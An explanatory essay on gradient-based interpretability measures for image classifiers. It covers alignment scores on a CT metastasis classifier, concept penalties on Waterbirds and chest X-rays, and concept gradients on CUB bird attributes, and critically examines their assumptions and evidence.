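### Directions that change the output and directions that don't

The CT images have 512 by 512 pixels, so each is a point in a space with 262,144 dimensions. With two classes, the classifier's output can be expressed as a single number f. At most images the gradient of f is not zero, and small changes to the pixels in the 262,143 independent directions perpendicular to it leave f constant, to a first approximation. Only the component of a change along the gradient affects f.

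Jin and colleagues describe this with a term from geometry, the fibred manifold. Images with the same output form a surface, or fibre, and the dimensions that lead from one fibre to another are sections. A classifier with K classes outputs K probabilities that add up to 1, so at most K − 1 of them can vary independently. An image with d pixels therefore has K − 1 section dimensions and d − K + 1 fibre dimensions. These counts hold near any image where K − 1 of the outputs have linearly independent gradients. They can fail where a two-class classifier has a gradient of zero.

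In the two-pixel example, where f = 3x₁ + x₂, the fibres are parallel straight lines. The images (1, 2) and (0, 5) both have a score of 5, so they lie on the same line. In a deep network, the fibres are curved, and the direction that changes the output varies from image to image.

An attribute divides the space in the same way, for example into surfaces on which every image has the same tumour extent. If the gradients of f and g are parallel throughout a small region, the classifier score there depends on the image only through the attribute. If they are perpendicular, a small step along the attribute's gradient doesn't change the score. Most real cases fall in between, and the angle between the gradients measures how close they are to either extreme.

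### The score for one attribute

For a two-class classifier and a single attribute, Jin and colleagues define the alignment score as

S(x) = (∇f(x) · ∇g(x))² / (|∇f(x)|² |∇g(x)|²).

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, and it lies between 0 and 1. If we change an image by a small step of fixed length, the score f rises fastest when the step follows ∇f. When the step follows ∇g instead, the change in f is that fastest rise multiplied by the cosine. The squared cosines for a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each can be read as a share of the total. Squaring also discards the sign, as Jin and colleagues intended, because they wanted to know only how closely the two gradients lie along the same line.

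In the two-pixel example, the dot product of (3, 1) and (1, 1) is 4 and their squared lengths are 10 and 2, so brightness has an alignment score of 4²/(10 × 2), or 0.8. Contrast gets the remaining 0.2, because its gradient is perpendicular to brightness's. The left pixel gets 0.9, and the attribute d = x₁ − 3x₂ gets 0.

The score doesn't depend on the attribute's units, since only the direction of ∇g matters. Extent in square pixels, extent in square millimetres and the square root of extent all get the same score. For the same reason, a two-class classifier gets the same score whether f is a logit or a probability, so S avoids the distortion that affects rates of change in probability near 0 and 1. The score does depend on the units of the pixels. If a camera records the left pixel with numbers twice as large, the score for brightness falls from 0.8 to 0.75.

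### Several attributes at once

If the classifier score were a function φ of m attributes and nothing else, the chain rule would give

∇f = w₁∇g₁ + … + wₘ∇gₘ,

where wᵢ is the rate at which φ changes with attribute i. A deep network is unlikely to satisfy this exactly, so Jin and colleagues choose the weights that bring the right-hand side as close as possible to ∇f. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the attribute gradients. Least squares then gives

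w = (GGᵀ)⁻¹G∇f and ∇f∥ = Gᵀw.

The vector ∇f∥ is the projection of the classifier's gradient onto the span of the attribute gradients, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The remainder, ∇f⊥ = ∇f − ∇f∥, is perpendicular to every attribute gradient. By Pythagoras, |∇f|² = |∇f∥|² + |∇f⊥|², so the joint alignment score can be defined as a share:

S(x) = |∇f∥(x)|² / |∇f(x)|².

With one attribute, this reduces to the squared cosine.

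The joint score is also the R² of a linear regression without an intercept, in which ∇f is the response, the attribute gradients are the predictors and each pixel is one observation. For two attributes it equals

S = (c₁² + c₂² − 2rc₁c₂) / (1 − r²),

where c₁ and c₂ are the cosines between the classifier's gradient and each attribute gradient, and r is the cosine between the two attribute gradients. If r is 0, the joint score is the sum of the separate scores. Otherwise it can be smaller or larger. In the two-pixel example, brightness and the left pixel have scores of 0.8 and 0.9 separately but only 1 together, because they overlap. *Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation* (2021) discusses the opposite case, known as enhancement, in which the R² of several predictors together exceeds the sum of their separate values.

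Enhancement can be extreme. Suppose the classifier's gradient is (0, 1) and two attributes have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The first attribute scores 0 and the second about 0.01, but together they score 1 because their gradients span the whole plane. The weights are −10 and 10, so the classifier's gradient is ten times the difference between two nearly identical attribute gradients. That difference may have no familiar name, even if both attributes do. The classifier responds to the second attribute only when the first stays constant.

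Adding an attribute to the list also never lowers the joint score, and with as many independent attributes as pixels, the score would be 1 for any classifier. Joint scores are therefore comparable only between lists of the same length.

### Following the gradient to the decision boundary

These scores describe the classifier at a single image, and its gradient may point elsewhere a short distance away. Jin and colleagues therefore define a second measure along a path. The path γ starts at the image and follows the classifier's gradient, dγ/dt = ∇f(γ), until it reaches the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. An image that is already above the boundary has to move against the gradient instead. The gradient flow measure is

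F(x) = ∫ |∇f∥|² dt / ∫ |∇f|² dt.

Along the path, f changes at the rate ∇f · ∇f = |∇f|², so the denominator is the total change in f between the image and the boundary. F is therefore an average of S over the path, with each stretch weighted by how much f changes along it. Unlike S, F depends on whether f is a logit or a probability. The path is the same in both cases, but a probability changes fastest near the boundary, so using it gives that stretch more weight.

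Suppose the two-pixel classifier has its boundary at f = 10. The path from the image (1, 2) runs straight to (2.5, 2.5). The gradients are constant along this path, so F for brightness is also 0.8. But if x₂ = 2x₁ in every realistic image, the path leaves the data manifold immediately. The path from a CT scan may likewise pass through images that don't resemble any patient's scan.

### Results for a metastasis classifier

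Jin and colleagues used a public collection of scans from 298 patients, 40 of whom developed distant metastases. For each patient, they took the slice with the largest tumour cross-section and set every pixel outside the tumour to zero. They trained a network with three convolutional layers and three fully connected layers on 209 patients. On the other 89, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 0.681, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

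They measured brightness, extent and log aspect ratio using the image-moment formulas. As a baseline, they measured random attributes, each a weighted sum of the pixels with weights drawn from a normal distribution. The table gives the mean value of S over the test images for each attribute, with the corresponding angle.

| Attribute | Mean S | Corresponding angle | Mean F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00082 | 88.4° | 0.00084 |
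| Extent | 0.038 | 78.8° | 0.034 |
| Log aspect ratio | 0.013 | 83.5° | 0.0041 |
| All three together | 0.12 | 69.7° | 0.14 |
| One random attribute | 0.0000036 | 89.9° | 0.0000044 |
| Three random attributes | 0.000012 | 89.8° | 0.000011 |

Extent aligned best with the classifier's gradient and brightness worst, both at the image and along the path to the boundary. The alignment of log aspect ratio was two thirds lower along the path than at the image, so the value at the image was a poor guide to the value along the path. Together, the three attributes account for only 12% of the squared gradient at the image.

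The three separate values of S add up to 0.052, less than half the joint value of 0.12, so enhancement must have occurred in at least some images. More than half of the joint score appears only when the attributes are combined, and cannot be credited to brightness, extent or shape alone. The brightness and extent gradients overlap because the brightness formula rises equally with every pixel and the extent formula rises with nearly every pixel outside the tumour. For a small tumour in the middle of the frame, the squared cosine between these two gradients is about 0.71.

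### Chance level in 262,144 dimensions

Scores such as 0.038 are far above chance, because almost any two directions in a space with this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The squared cosines between the classifier's gradient and a full set of d perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected squared cosine is 1/d. For d = 262,144 this is about 0.0000038, close to the 0.0000036 that Jin and colleagues found. For three random attributes the expected joint score is 3/d, or about 0.0000114, and they found 0.000012.

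*High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026) gives the distribution of the squared cosine with a random normal direction, which is a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. Its standard deviation is about 1.4/d, so a random direction rarely scores more than a few times the average. Extent scored about 10,000 times as high as the random attribute, and brightness about 230 times as high.

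Jin and colleagues checked these differences with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of scores by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. All three attributes, and their combination, differed from the random attributes with p < 0.001. This doesn't show that the attributes are important, because chance level is only four millionths of the squared gradient, and an attribute that accounted for one ten-thousandth would also pass the test.

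Random weights are also an easy baseline to beat. The gradient of a random attribute looks like static, whereas the gradients of brightness and extent vary smoothly across the frame. Parts of the classifier's gradient may be smooth too, since the network's average pooling spreads the gradient evenly over neighbouring activations. Two smooth patterns resemble each other by chance more often than a smooth pattern resembles static, because neighbouring pixels do not vary independently. If both patterns were constant over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each would have only 1,024 independent values, and the expected squared cosine would be 1/1,024, or 0.00098. Brightness, at 0.00082, would then be no better than chance, although extent would still be far above it. Real gradients are less regular, so this example only roughly indicates how much the baseline could matter.

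Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test whether two maps of the brain's surface match. According to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, nearby regions tend to have similar values, which makes spurious associations more common, so the random maps used for comparison have to be as smooth as the real ones. For the tumour attributes, the comparison could use random smooth patterns, or the attributes' own gradients after a random shift or rotation.

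### The black background

Masking the scans creates another problem, because the published formulas take gradients over all 262,144 pixels, most of which lie outside the tumour and are black. The extent formula gives distant pixels the highest rates, so hardly any of its gradient lies inside the tumour. For a uniform round tumour with a radius of 30 pixels in the middle of the frame, the pixels inside it contribute less than a millionth of the squared length of the extent gradient and about 1% of the squared length of the brightness gradient. The extent score therefore depends almost entirely on how the network would respond if the black background became brighter, which never happens in the masked scans.

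A third pixel in the two-pixel example shows what can go wrong. Let x₃ be a background pixel that is black in every real image, let brightness be x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and let the classifier be

f = 3x₁ + x₂ + kx₃.

The value of k does not affect the classifier's output for any real image, but the alignment score for brightness is 0.53 if k = 0, 0.86 if k = 2, and 0 if k = −4. A convolutional network has less freedom, because the filters that process the background also process the tumour. But its training data contain no bright backgrounds, so training does not directly test its response to one. Restricting both gradients to the tumour's pixels would remove this problem but would also exclude changes in which a tumour grows beyond its present outline.

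### Alignment and the strength of the response

Dividing the classifier's score by ten makes its response to brightness ten times weaker, but the alignment score for brightness in the two-pixel example stays at 0.8. The concept gradient of Bai and colleagues, which measures the change in the classifier's score per unit of the attribute, would fall from 2 to 0.2. Alignment measures the attribute's share of the classifier's total sensitivity, so it can also fall when the response to the attribute hasn't changed. For example, if a network becomes more sensitive to faint pixel noise, its alignment score for size falls, even if a larger tumour changes its output exactly as before.

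Because the scores discard the sign, a network whose predicted risk of metastasis rose with tumour size and one whose predicted risk fell could both score 0.038 for extent. So could a network whose predicted risk rose with size in half the patients and fell in the rest. The published scores therefore do not show whether this network associated size with metastasis in the way a doctor would expect.

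Jin and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the size of the alignment is hard to relate to how important an attribute is to the classifier, and turned to removing the attribute from the test images and measuring the loss of accuracy. *Towards Better Interpretability and Controllability by Exploring Latent Space Geometry* (Jin, 2025) presents gradient alignment alongside such interventions and a third approach, which divides the variance of a network's predictions among attributes.

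### Other evidence on the same patients

The network that Jin and colleagues measured was not strong. They prepared their images in the same way as Diamant, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019), who divided the patients in the same public collection differently and reached a balanced accuracy of 88% in *Deep learning in head & neck cancer outcome prediction*. A favourable division may explain part of that figure. Diamant and colleagues' network ranked a patient with metastasis above one without in 88% of pairs. Lombardo, Kurz and colleagues (2021), in *Distant metastasis time to event analysis with CNNs*, built a similar network, tested it on three different thirds of nearly the same patients, and got results of 75%, 83% and 67%.

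An alignment score can correctly describe a weak classifier, but the findings may not apply to a better one. If a network has learned little about metastasis, its gradient may be largely the result of chance in training.

Lombardo and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to size and brightness that didn't use gradients. They trained networks on bare outlines, with every pixel inside the tumour set to 1 and every pixel outside set to −1, and tested them on patients from three other hospitals. They measured performance by concordance, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients that a network ranks correctly by risk.

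| Network | Input | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | Full scan of the tumour | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 3D | Outline only | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2D | Full scan of the tumour | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 2D | Outline only | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The 3D networks performed almost as well without the grey values. The 2D networks, which used single slices as Jin and colleagues' network did, performed worse at two hospitals and better at the third, and none of the differences was significant. Size and shape therefore seem to provide most of the useful information in these scans, which fits the higher alignment scores for extent and aspect ratio. The two results agree only loosely, because Lombardo and colleagues trained new networks on the outlines. Their experiment measures what information is available, and a network that receives grey values might still use them.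 Brightness as Jin and colleagues define it also increases with area, so an outline contains some information about it.

None of the three attributes measures texture, which could account for some of the remaining 88% of the squared gradient. For each of 64 filters in their network's last convolutional layer, Diamant and colleagues generated an image that activates the filter as strongly as possible. Many of these images scored high on a texture measurement that an earlier study had found to predict metastasis. This suggests that the filters encode texture but not that the output depends on it, and the results with outlines suggest that texture adds little to accuracy. The unexplained part may also be sensitivity to patterns that have no name. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when a model mostly uses attributes that nobody thought to include.

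### Training a network to align with chosen attributes

Because the alignment score is a smooth function of the network's weights, it can serve as a training target as well as a measurement. Jin and colleagues trained a second network to minimise

(classification loss) − Σ λᵢSᵢ(x),

where Sᵢ is the separate alignment score of attribute i and λᵢ sets the size of its reward. The computer must work out how the gradient of f changes with each weight, so they built both networks from smooth functions. They set each λᵢ to 0.00003.

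| Attribute | Mean S, plain | Mean S, rewarded | Mean F, plain | Mean F, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00082 | 0.0034 | 0.00084 | 0.0034 |
| Extent | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Log aspect ratio | 0.013 | 0.0095 | 0.0041 | 0.0020 |
| All three together | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The second network had a balanced accuracy of 0.688, against 0.681 for the first. If metastases were as common in the test set as in the whole collection, about 12 patients in the test set had them. One more correct answer among the other 77 would raise balanced accuracy by 0.0065, which is nearly the whole difference between the networks, so their accuracies are practically equal. Jin and colleagues conclude from the second network's higher joint alignment that the reward made it more interpretable without making it less accurate.

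The details make this less convincing. Training rewarded the sum of the separate scores, but that sum fell from 0.052 to 0.037 on the test images. Of the separate scores, only brightness, which started lowest, rose. The reward was also tiny, lowering the loss by at most 0.00009 per image, compared with the usual loss of 0.69 for a 50:50 guess. Jin and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for the increases in brightness and in the joint score, but their test compares scores across images for just one network trained with the reward and one trained without it. Two networks trained without the reward might also differ if they started from different random weights. Separating the effect of the reward from that variation would require several networks of each kind.

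### Training a network to ignore a shortcut

One can also penalise a network for depending on an attribute, as Fel and colleagues did for concepts in a hidden layer. In its simplest form, their penalty is the average of (∇f · v)², where v is the concept's direction in the layer and f is the score for a class. Unlike S, it isn't divided by the squared length of ∇f, so a network cannot reduce it just by becoming more sensitive to other things.

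Fel and colleagues' main vision test used Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In their version, all 2,066 training images showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. To find the background direction, they placed 64 birds on both backgrounds and took the difference between the mean activations, which did not require the birds' classes.

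They trained DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and tested it on birds that each appeared on both land and water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background, was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the various penalties on the last layer. Background is not a continuous attribute here, but the penalty needs only a direction, so it could use an RCV for size instead.

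When the network below the penalised layer stayed fixed, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of formula. Using the difference between means as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the direction of a classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80%. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes.

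Fel and colleagues saw a similar improvement on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. The researchers trained on images in which the drain and the collapse always occurred together. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Penalising the direction of the drain made up most of that difference.

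### When the measure becomes the target

Training can lower the penalty in ways other than making the network ignore the shortcut. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed, the network started encoding the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. They therefore recalculated the direction every 100 training steps in their main experiments. Some versions of the penalty also multiply the gradient by the amount of the concept in the activations. Training can lower these versions by removing the background from the layer, even though the goal was only to stop the output from depending on it.

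A linear test can also miss information that is still in the network. For comparison, Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, which removes a concept from a layer by making the average activations the same for images with and without it. At an intermediate layer, refitted linear detectors did little better than chance at telling land from water, but a non-linear detector was still almost perfect. Two layers later, linear detectors could tell the two backgrounds apart again.

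Once training has optimised a score, the score is no longer independent evidence about the network. Fel and colleagues had other evidence, because their penalty did not include accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. The main evidence that the reward worked on the tumour network is a rise in the alignment score, the same kind of quantity that training rewarded. Alignment can rise without any change in a classifier's output on real images. In the three-pixel classifier, for example, raising k from 0 to 2 lifts alignment with brightness from 0.53 to 0.86 but leaves the output for every real image the same. An independent test would change the size of tumours in realistic scans and check whether the rewarded network's predictions follow size more closely than the plain network's.

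## Bird attributes and the change in a prediction per unit of an attribute

The alignment score measures an attribute's share of a classifier's sensitivity, but not the direction or strength of the response. Both are needed to work out how much the score for "crow" falls as a bird's wings get lighter. The concept gradient of Bai and colleagues provides both by estimating the change in the classifier score per unit of the attribute when the image changes as little as possible. *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of their paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports different experimental results.

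### From the chain rule to a formula

Suppose an image has only one pixel, x. If brightening it raises the score f at a rate of 6 and the attribute g at a rate of 2, then f rises at a rate of 3 per unit of g. This is the chain rule, df/dg = f′(x)/g′(x), which holds wherever g′(x) is not zero.

The same reasoning works for an image with many pixels if there are as many attributes as pixels and the attributes' gradients are linearly independent. The attribute values then determine the image, at least among nearby images, so the score is a function of the attributes and has an ordinary derivative with respect to each one. In the two-pixel example, where f = 3x₁ + x₂, brightness b and the left pixel l determine both pixels. Since f = b + 2l, the derivative is 1 with respect to b and 2 with respect to l.

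Usually there are far more pixels than attributes. The matrix of attribute gradients then has no inverse, so Bai and colleagues use its pseudo-inverse, which gives the same least-squares weights that Jin and colleagues computed on the way to the joint alignment score. For a single attribute, the formula reduces to

concept gradient = (∇f · ∇g) / |∇g|².

For brightness in the two-pixel example, the dot product is 4 and the squared length of (1, 1) is 2, so the concept gradient is 2. The gradient is 3 for the left pixel, 1 for contrast and 0 for the attribute d = x₁ − 3x₂. Computing the gradients for brightness and the left pixel jointly instead of separately lowers the value for brightness from 2 to 1 and the value for the left pixel from 3 to 2.

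If the score depends on the image only through one attribute, as 3x₁ + 3x₂ does through brightness, the formula gives the exact derivative. Otherwise, the result depends on the path chosen.

### The directions set to zero

Bai and colleagues prove a theorem that shows where this choice enters. Consider any smooth path through the space of images, x(c), along which the attribute takes the value c. Because g(x(c)) = c, the chain rule gives ∇g · x′(c) = 1. Every path that satisfies this has the form

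x′(c) = ∇g/|∇g|² + u, with ∇g · u = 0.

All the paths share the first term. They differ only in u, which leaves the attribute unchanged to a first approximation. The score changes along the path at the rate

(concept gradient) + ∇f · u.

The concept gradient is the rate when u = 0. For brightness, u can be any change of the form (s, −s), and the rate is 2 + 2s. The path along the realistic images has a rate of 5/3, which corresponds to s = −1/6.

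Bai and colleagues defend u = 0 with an example in which one input stands for colour, another stands for shape, and the score is colour minus shape. A path can raise colour by 1 and shape by any amount α, so the score changes by 1 − α. They say only α = 0 gives the right answer, because the aim is to change colour while keeping everything else fixed.

That conclusion is right for their example, where colour and shape are separate inputs. In a photograph, the smallest pixel change holds another nameable attribute constant only if that attribute's gradient is perpendicular to ∇g, which it generally isn't. The smallest change that raises brightness leaves contrast the same but also brightens the left pixel. The smallest change that raises tumour extent mostly brightens the far corners of the frame.

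The published version also argues that the minimum-norm choice avoids overestimating an attribute's importance. But the smallest change to the image need not produce the smallest change in the score. Brightness gets a concept gradient of 2, although the classifier's score changes by only 5/3 per unit of brightness along the realistic images.

### One dot product, several scores

The concept gradient, the alignment score and the sensitivity along a concept vector each divide the dot product ∇f · ∇g by a different quantity. The table gives their values for brightness in the two-pixel example, then again after a change to the classifier and after a change of units.

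| Score | Computed from ∇f · ∇g by | Original | f divided by 10 | Brightness in units a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | No division | 4 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Sensitivity along the concept vector | Dividing by the length of ∇g | 2.83 | 0.283 | 2.83 |
| Concept gradient | Dividing by the squared length of ∇g | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Alignment score | Dividing by the lengths of ∇f and ∇g, then squaring | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

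Only the concept gradient behaves like a rate per unit of the attribute. If each unit of brightness is a tenth as large, the score changes a tenth as much per unit.

Bai and colleagues show why this can matter in a hidden layer. Their network computes the score 0.1x₁ + x₂, and its hidden layer stores x₁ divided by 100. In that layer, the sensitivities along the concept vectors for x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 1, which wrongly makes x₁ appear more important than x₂. The concept gradients are 0.1 and 1, which match the coefficients in the score.

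However, this works because each attribute in the example corresponds to a single input. Brightness depends on both pixels, so its concept gradient changes when a camera records one of them on a different scale. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how the layer represents the image. The joint values for brightness and the left pixel would still be 1 and 2 after the change of scale, because two attributes determine two pixels, so there is no choice of path.

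### Learning an attribute function from labels

No formula computes "has a hooked bill" from pixels, so Bai and colleagues train a model to do it. They copy the classifier, replace its classes with attributes and fine-tune the copy on attribute labels. The fine-tuned copy is the attribute function g. Unlike a concept activation vector, it can represent an attribute that is a nonlinear function of the activations.

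They also need to choose a layer at which to compare the gradients. They first freeze all the copied weights, then unfreeze the last layer, train until the model stops improving and measure its accuracy on held-out images. They repeat this with one more layer unfrozen each time, moving towards the input, until the accuracy levels off. They compare the gradients at the input to the unfrozen layers, where f and g still have the same activations.

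This rule selects the latest layer that still contains enough information to predict the attributes. Earlier layers contain more redundant information. Suppose two activations always have the same value, but the classifier uses only one and the attribute model uses only the other. The two models' gradients are then perpendicular and the concept gradient is zero, even though the classifier depends entirely on the attribute. Training the attribute model by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier makes it more likely that both models use the same activations.

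The result can therefore depend heavily on the attribute model. In the preprint's test on bird photographs, the method scored 0.87 with gradients taken at the pixels and Inception v3 as the architecture for both models. The score fell to 0.54 with a ResNet50 attribute model and 0.49 with a VGG16 one. It was 0.58 when the attribute model was also an Inception v3 but started from general ImageNet weights instead of the bird classifier's. That model also predicted the attributes less accurately (92% against 97%), which may explain part of the drop. Two attribute models can make nearly the same predictions on real images and still have different gradients, so an attribute's concept gradient is defined only for a particular attribute model.

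### Detecting an attribute and changing it

Even a perfect attribute model can have a gradient that doesn't match how activations move when the attribute changes. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ = c + n and a₂ = n, where c is the attribute and n is the lighting, which varies independently of c. The attribute model must subtract the lighting to recover c, so it is g = a₁ − a₂, with gradient (1, −1). If the score is 3a₁ + a₂, the concept gradient is 1. But raising c by 1 with the lighting fixed raises only a₁, which raises the score by 3. The two values differ because the concept gradient uses the smallest change in the activations that raises g by 1, and that change also corresponds to dimmer light.

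Fel and colleagues take two terms for this from brain-imaging work by Haufe and colleagues. A filter is the direction from which one can best read an attribute, here (1, −1), and a pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the attribute changes, here (1, 0). *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports a simulation with a similar structure. The attribute shifted the activations along one axis, and random distractors moved them in other directions. The direction of a trained linear classifier diverged from the true axis as the distractors changed, whereas a pattern estimate matched that axis exactly.

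On Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues also tried a continuous range of directions from the filter to the pattern, and results improved steadily as the direction approached the pattern. This is a reason to doubt that an attribute model's gradient is the right direction to follow, although it doesn't directly test the concept gradient. The pattern also has a drawback, because it includes anything else that tends to change with the attribute in the data.

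### A test with a known answer

The preprint includes one test in which the correct derivatives are known. It has two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65, two continuous attributes and a target:

c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀), c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁), y = 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁.

The target therefore changes by 0.3633 per unit of c₀ and by 0.2271 per unit of c₁ at every point. Bai and colleagues trained one network to predict y and two more to predict the attributes, then tried to recover the two constants. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the concept gradient, and 0.0564, 0.0347 and 0.0663 for concept vectors in three hidden layers.

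The square root of 0.0036 is 0.06, so the typical error was about a fifth of the values being estimated. Some of this error probably comes from dividing by a small gradient. At the edge of the range, the slope of c₁ falls to about 0.05, so an error of 0.01 in the slope of the trained network for y would change the concept gradient by 0.2, nearly as much as the true value. The same problem can arise with real images wherever an attribute barely changes with the input.

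The comparison also favours the concept gradient because of a difference in units. A concept vector's sensitivity is a rate per unit of distance in the layer, whereas the correct answers are rates per unit of the attribute. Some of the concept vectors' error could come from this mismatch rather than from the attributes being curved. Dividing their sensitivities once more by the length of the fitted vector would have separated the two explanations.

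The published version leaves this test out, and neither version tests a continuous attribute of an image.

### What the bird labels contain

The main experiments in both versions use photographs of birds from CUB-200-2011. The dataset has 11,788 images of 200 species and 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, with 15 attributes for belly colour alone, according to its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*. Continuous properties are recorded in bins. For example, the attributes that *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) lists for one bird include "medium" size (9 to 16 inches) and a bill shorter than the head. A unit of such an attribute is a unit of a detector's output, so the concept gradient doesn't measure how the prediction changes per inch.

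Bai and colleagues used the cleaned labels from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One crowdworker had labelled each photograph, and different workers might call the same belly red or rufous. *Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every image of that species the same labels. For example, if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. The paper then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote.

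For each image, Bai and colleagues ranked these attributes by concept gradient for the bird's species. They computed recall@30, the share of the attributes labelled present that rank in the top 30. A typical image has 30 to 40 attributes present. A random ranking would score about 0.27, because 30 is 27% of the 112 attributes.

| Network | Preprint: TCAV | Preprint: concept gradient | Published, per image: concept vector | Published, per image: concept gradient | Published, per species: TCAV | Published, per species: concept gradient |
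|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The concept gradient scored highest in every comparison, but its scores were no longer near-perfect in the published version, which scores each image against its own labels and each species against the majority. For single images, its advantage on Inception v3 fell from 25 percentage points to about 6.

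### Attributes that are present but unused

A method scores higher on Recall@30 when it ranks highly the attributes that a bird has. Bai and colleagues treat these attributes as the important ones, but a classifier could recognise a crow by its bill and ignore its black wings. It could also rely on the absence of an attribute. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, the absence of brown upperparts and the absence of an eyebrow stripe each contribute about 3% to a model's prediction for one bird, roughly as much as many of the attributes present.

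Species-level labels make the problem worse. A model can get all of them right by identifying the species and looking up its attributes, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The attribute models in the bird test start as copies of a species classifier, so they could do this.

It would also produce excellent recall. Suppose the attribute model for "black wings" adds up the classifier's scores for the n species with black wings. If the layer is the 200 species scores, the concept gradient of black wings is 1/n for each of those n species and 0 for every other. Every attribute labelled present then outranks every attribute labelled absent, even if the classifier recognises each species by a watermark in the corner of the photograph.

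An accurate attribute model could do well on this test without the classifier, by ranking the attributes using its own predictions. In the published test on Inception v3, the concept gradient's attribute model was 79% accurate and the concept vectors were 71% accurate. The concept gradient's higher recall may partly reflect this difference in accuracy. A useful control would rank the attributes by the attribute model's output alone, to measure how much the classifier's gradient adds.

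Saralajew and colleagues found evidence that species-level labels encourage the shortcut. These labels matched the original image-level ones for only about 82% of image-attribute pairs, often because the relevant part of the bird wasn't visible. When models were trained to predict the species-level labels from small patches of the image, they used the head as a proxy for attributes of the body, wings and tail. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained to identify species from the image-level attributes alone was right 37.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues' image classifiers reached 76% to 80%, so they probably used a lot of information that the attribute list doesn't cover, although noise in the labels accounts for some of the gap.

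High recall is still some evidence, because it shows that raising the attribute model's output tends to raise the score of the species that have the attribute, but it doesn't show that the classifier looks at the bird's wings.

### Why normalisation hardly mattered

Bai and colleagues compared four ways of normalising the dot product on Inception v3. In the preprint, recall@30 was 0.982 for all four. In the published version, it ranged from 0.601 to 0.612 per image and was 0.783 per species for all four. They conclude that gradients in trained networks are well behaved enough that the choice of normalisation makes little difference.

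Most of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. Dividing by the length of ∇f can't change the order of the attributes within an image, since that length is the same for all of them. The per-species score counts how often the concept gradient is positive, as TCAV does with its sensitivities. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the four results per species had to be identical.

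Only the length of ∇g could have affected the order of the attributes within an image. The bird attributes all came from similar detectors trained on yes-or-no labels, so their gradients may have had similar lengths. For measured attributes, the length would also depend on the unit. Switching wing length from centimetres to millimetres divides its concept gradient by ten, which could move it from the top of a list to the bottom. To compare wing length with hue, one could multiply each concept gradient by the attribute's typical spread across images, which gives the expected change in the score for ordinary variation in that attribute.

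### Why joint computation failed the bird test

When Bai and colleagues computed the concept gradients of all 112 attributes jointly instead of separately, recall@30 fell from 0.98 to 0.31 in the preprint and from 0.61 to 0.35 per image in the published version. In the preprint, joint recall at 30, 40 and 50 was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.51, slightly above the 0.27, 0.36 and 0.45 expected from random rankings. They recommend separate computation because it agrees better with the human labels.

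A small example in the paper shows that a joint result can look wrong but be correct. The score is x₀ + x₁, and the attributes are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The concept gradients are 1 and 1.09 when computed separately (the paper gives the second as 1.01) and −9 and 10 when computed jointly. The joint gradient for c₀ is negative because raising c₀ by 1 while holding c₁ constant raises x₀ by 1 and lowers x₁ by 10, so the score changes by 1 − 10 = −9.

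If a bird had both attributes, the yardstick would give a higher score to a ranking with both near the top. The value of −9 would put c₀ below attributes that the bird lacks and that have no effect, so an exact calculation would get a lower score. The joint question is also a strange one to ask about birds, because it concerns the effect of blacker wings while the detectors for a black back, a black crown and every other wing colour stay constant. Few real birds differ in that way.

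But the joint calculation may also be inaccurate. When attribute gradients are nearly parallel, small errors in them cause large errors in the joint values. If a learned model of c₁ had the gradient (1, 0.05) instead of (1, 0.1), the joint values would change from −9 and 10 to −19 and 20, while the separate value for c₁ would change only from 1.09 to 1.05. With 112 overlapping attributes, many of the joint values could be mostly noise.

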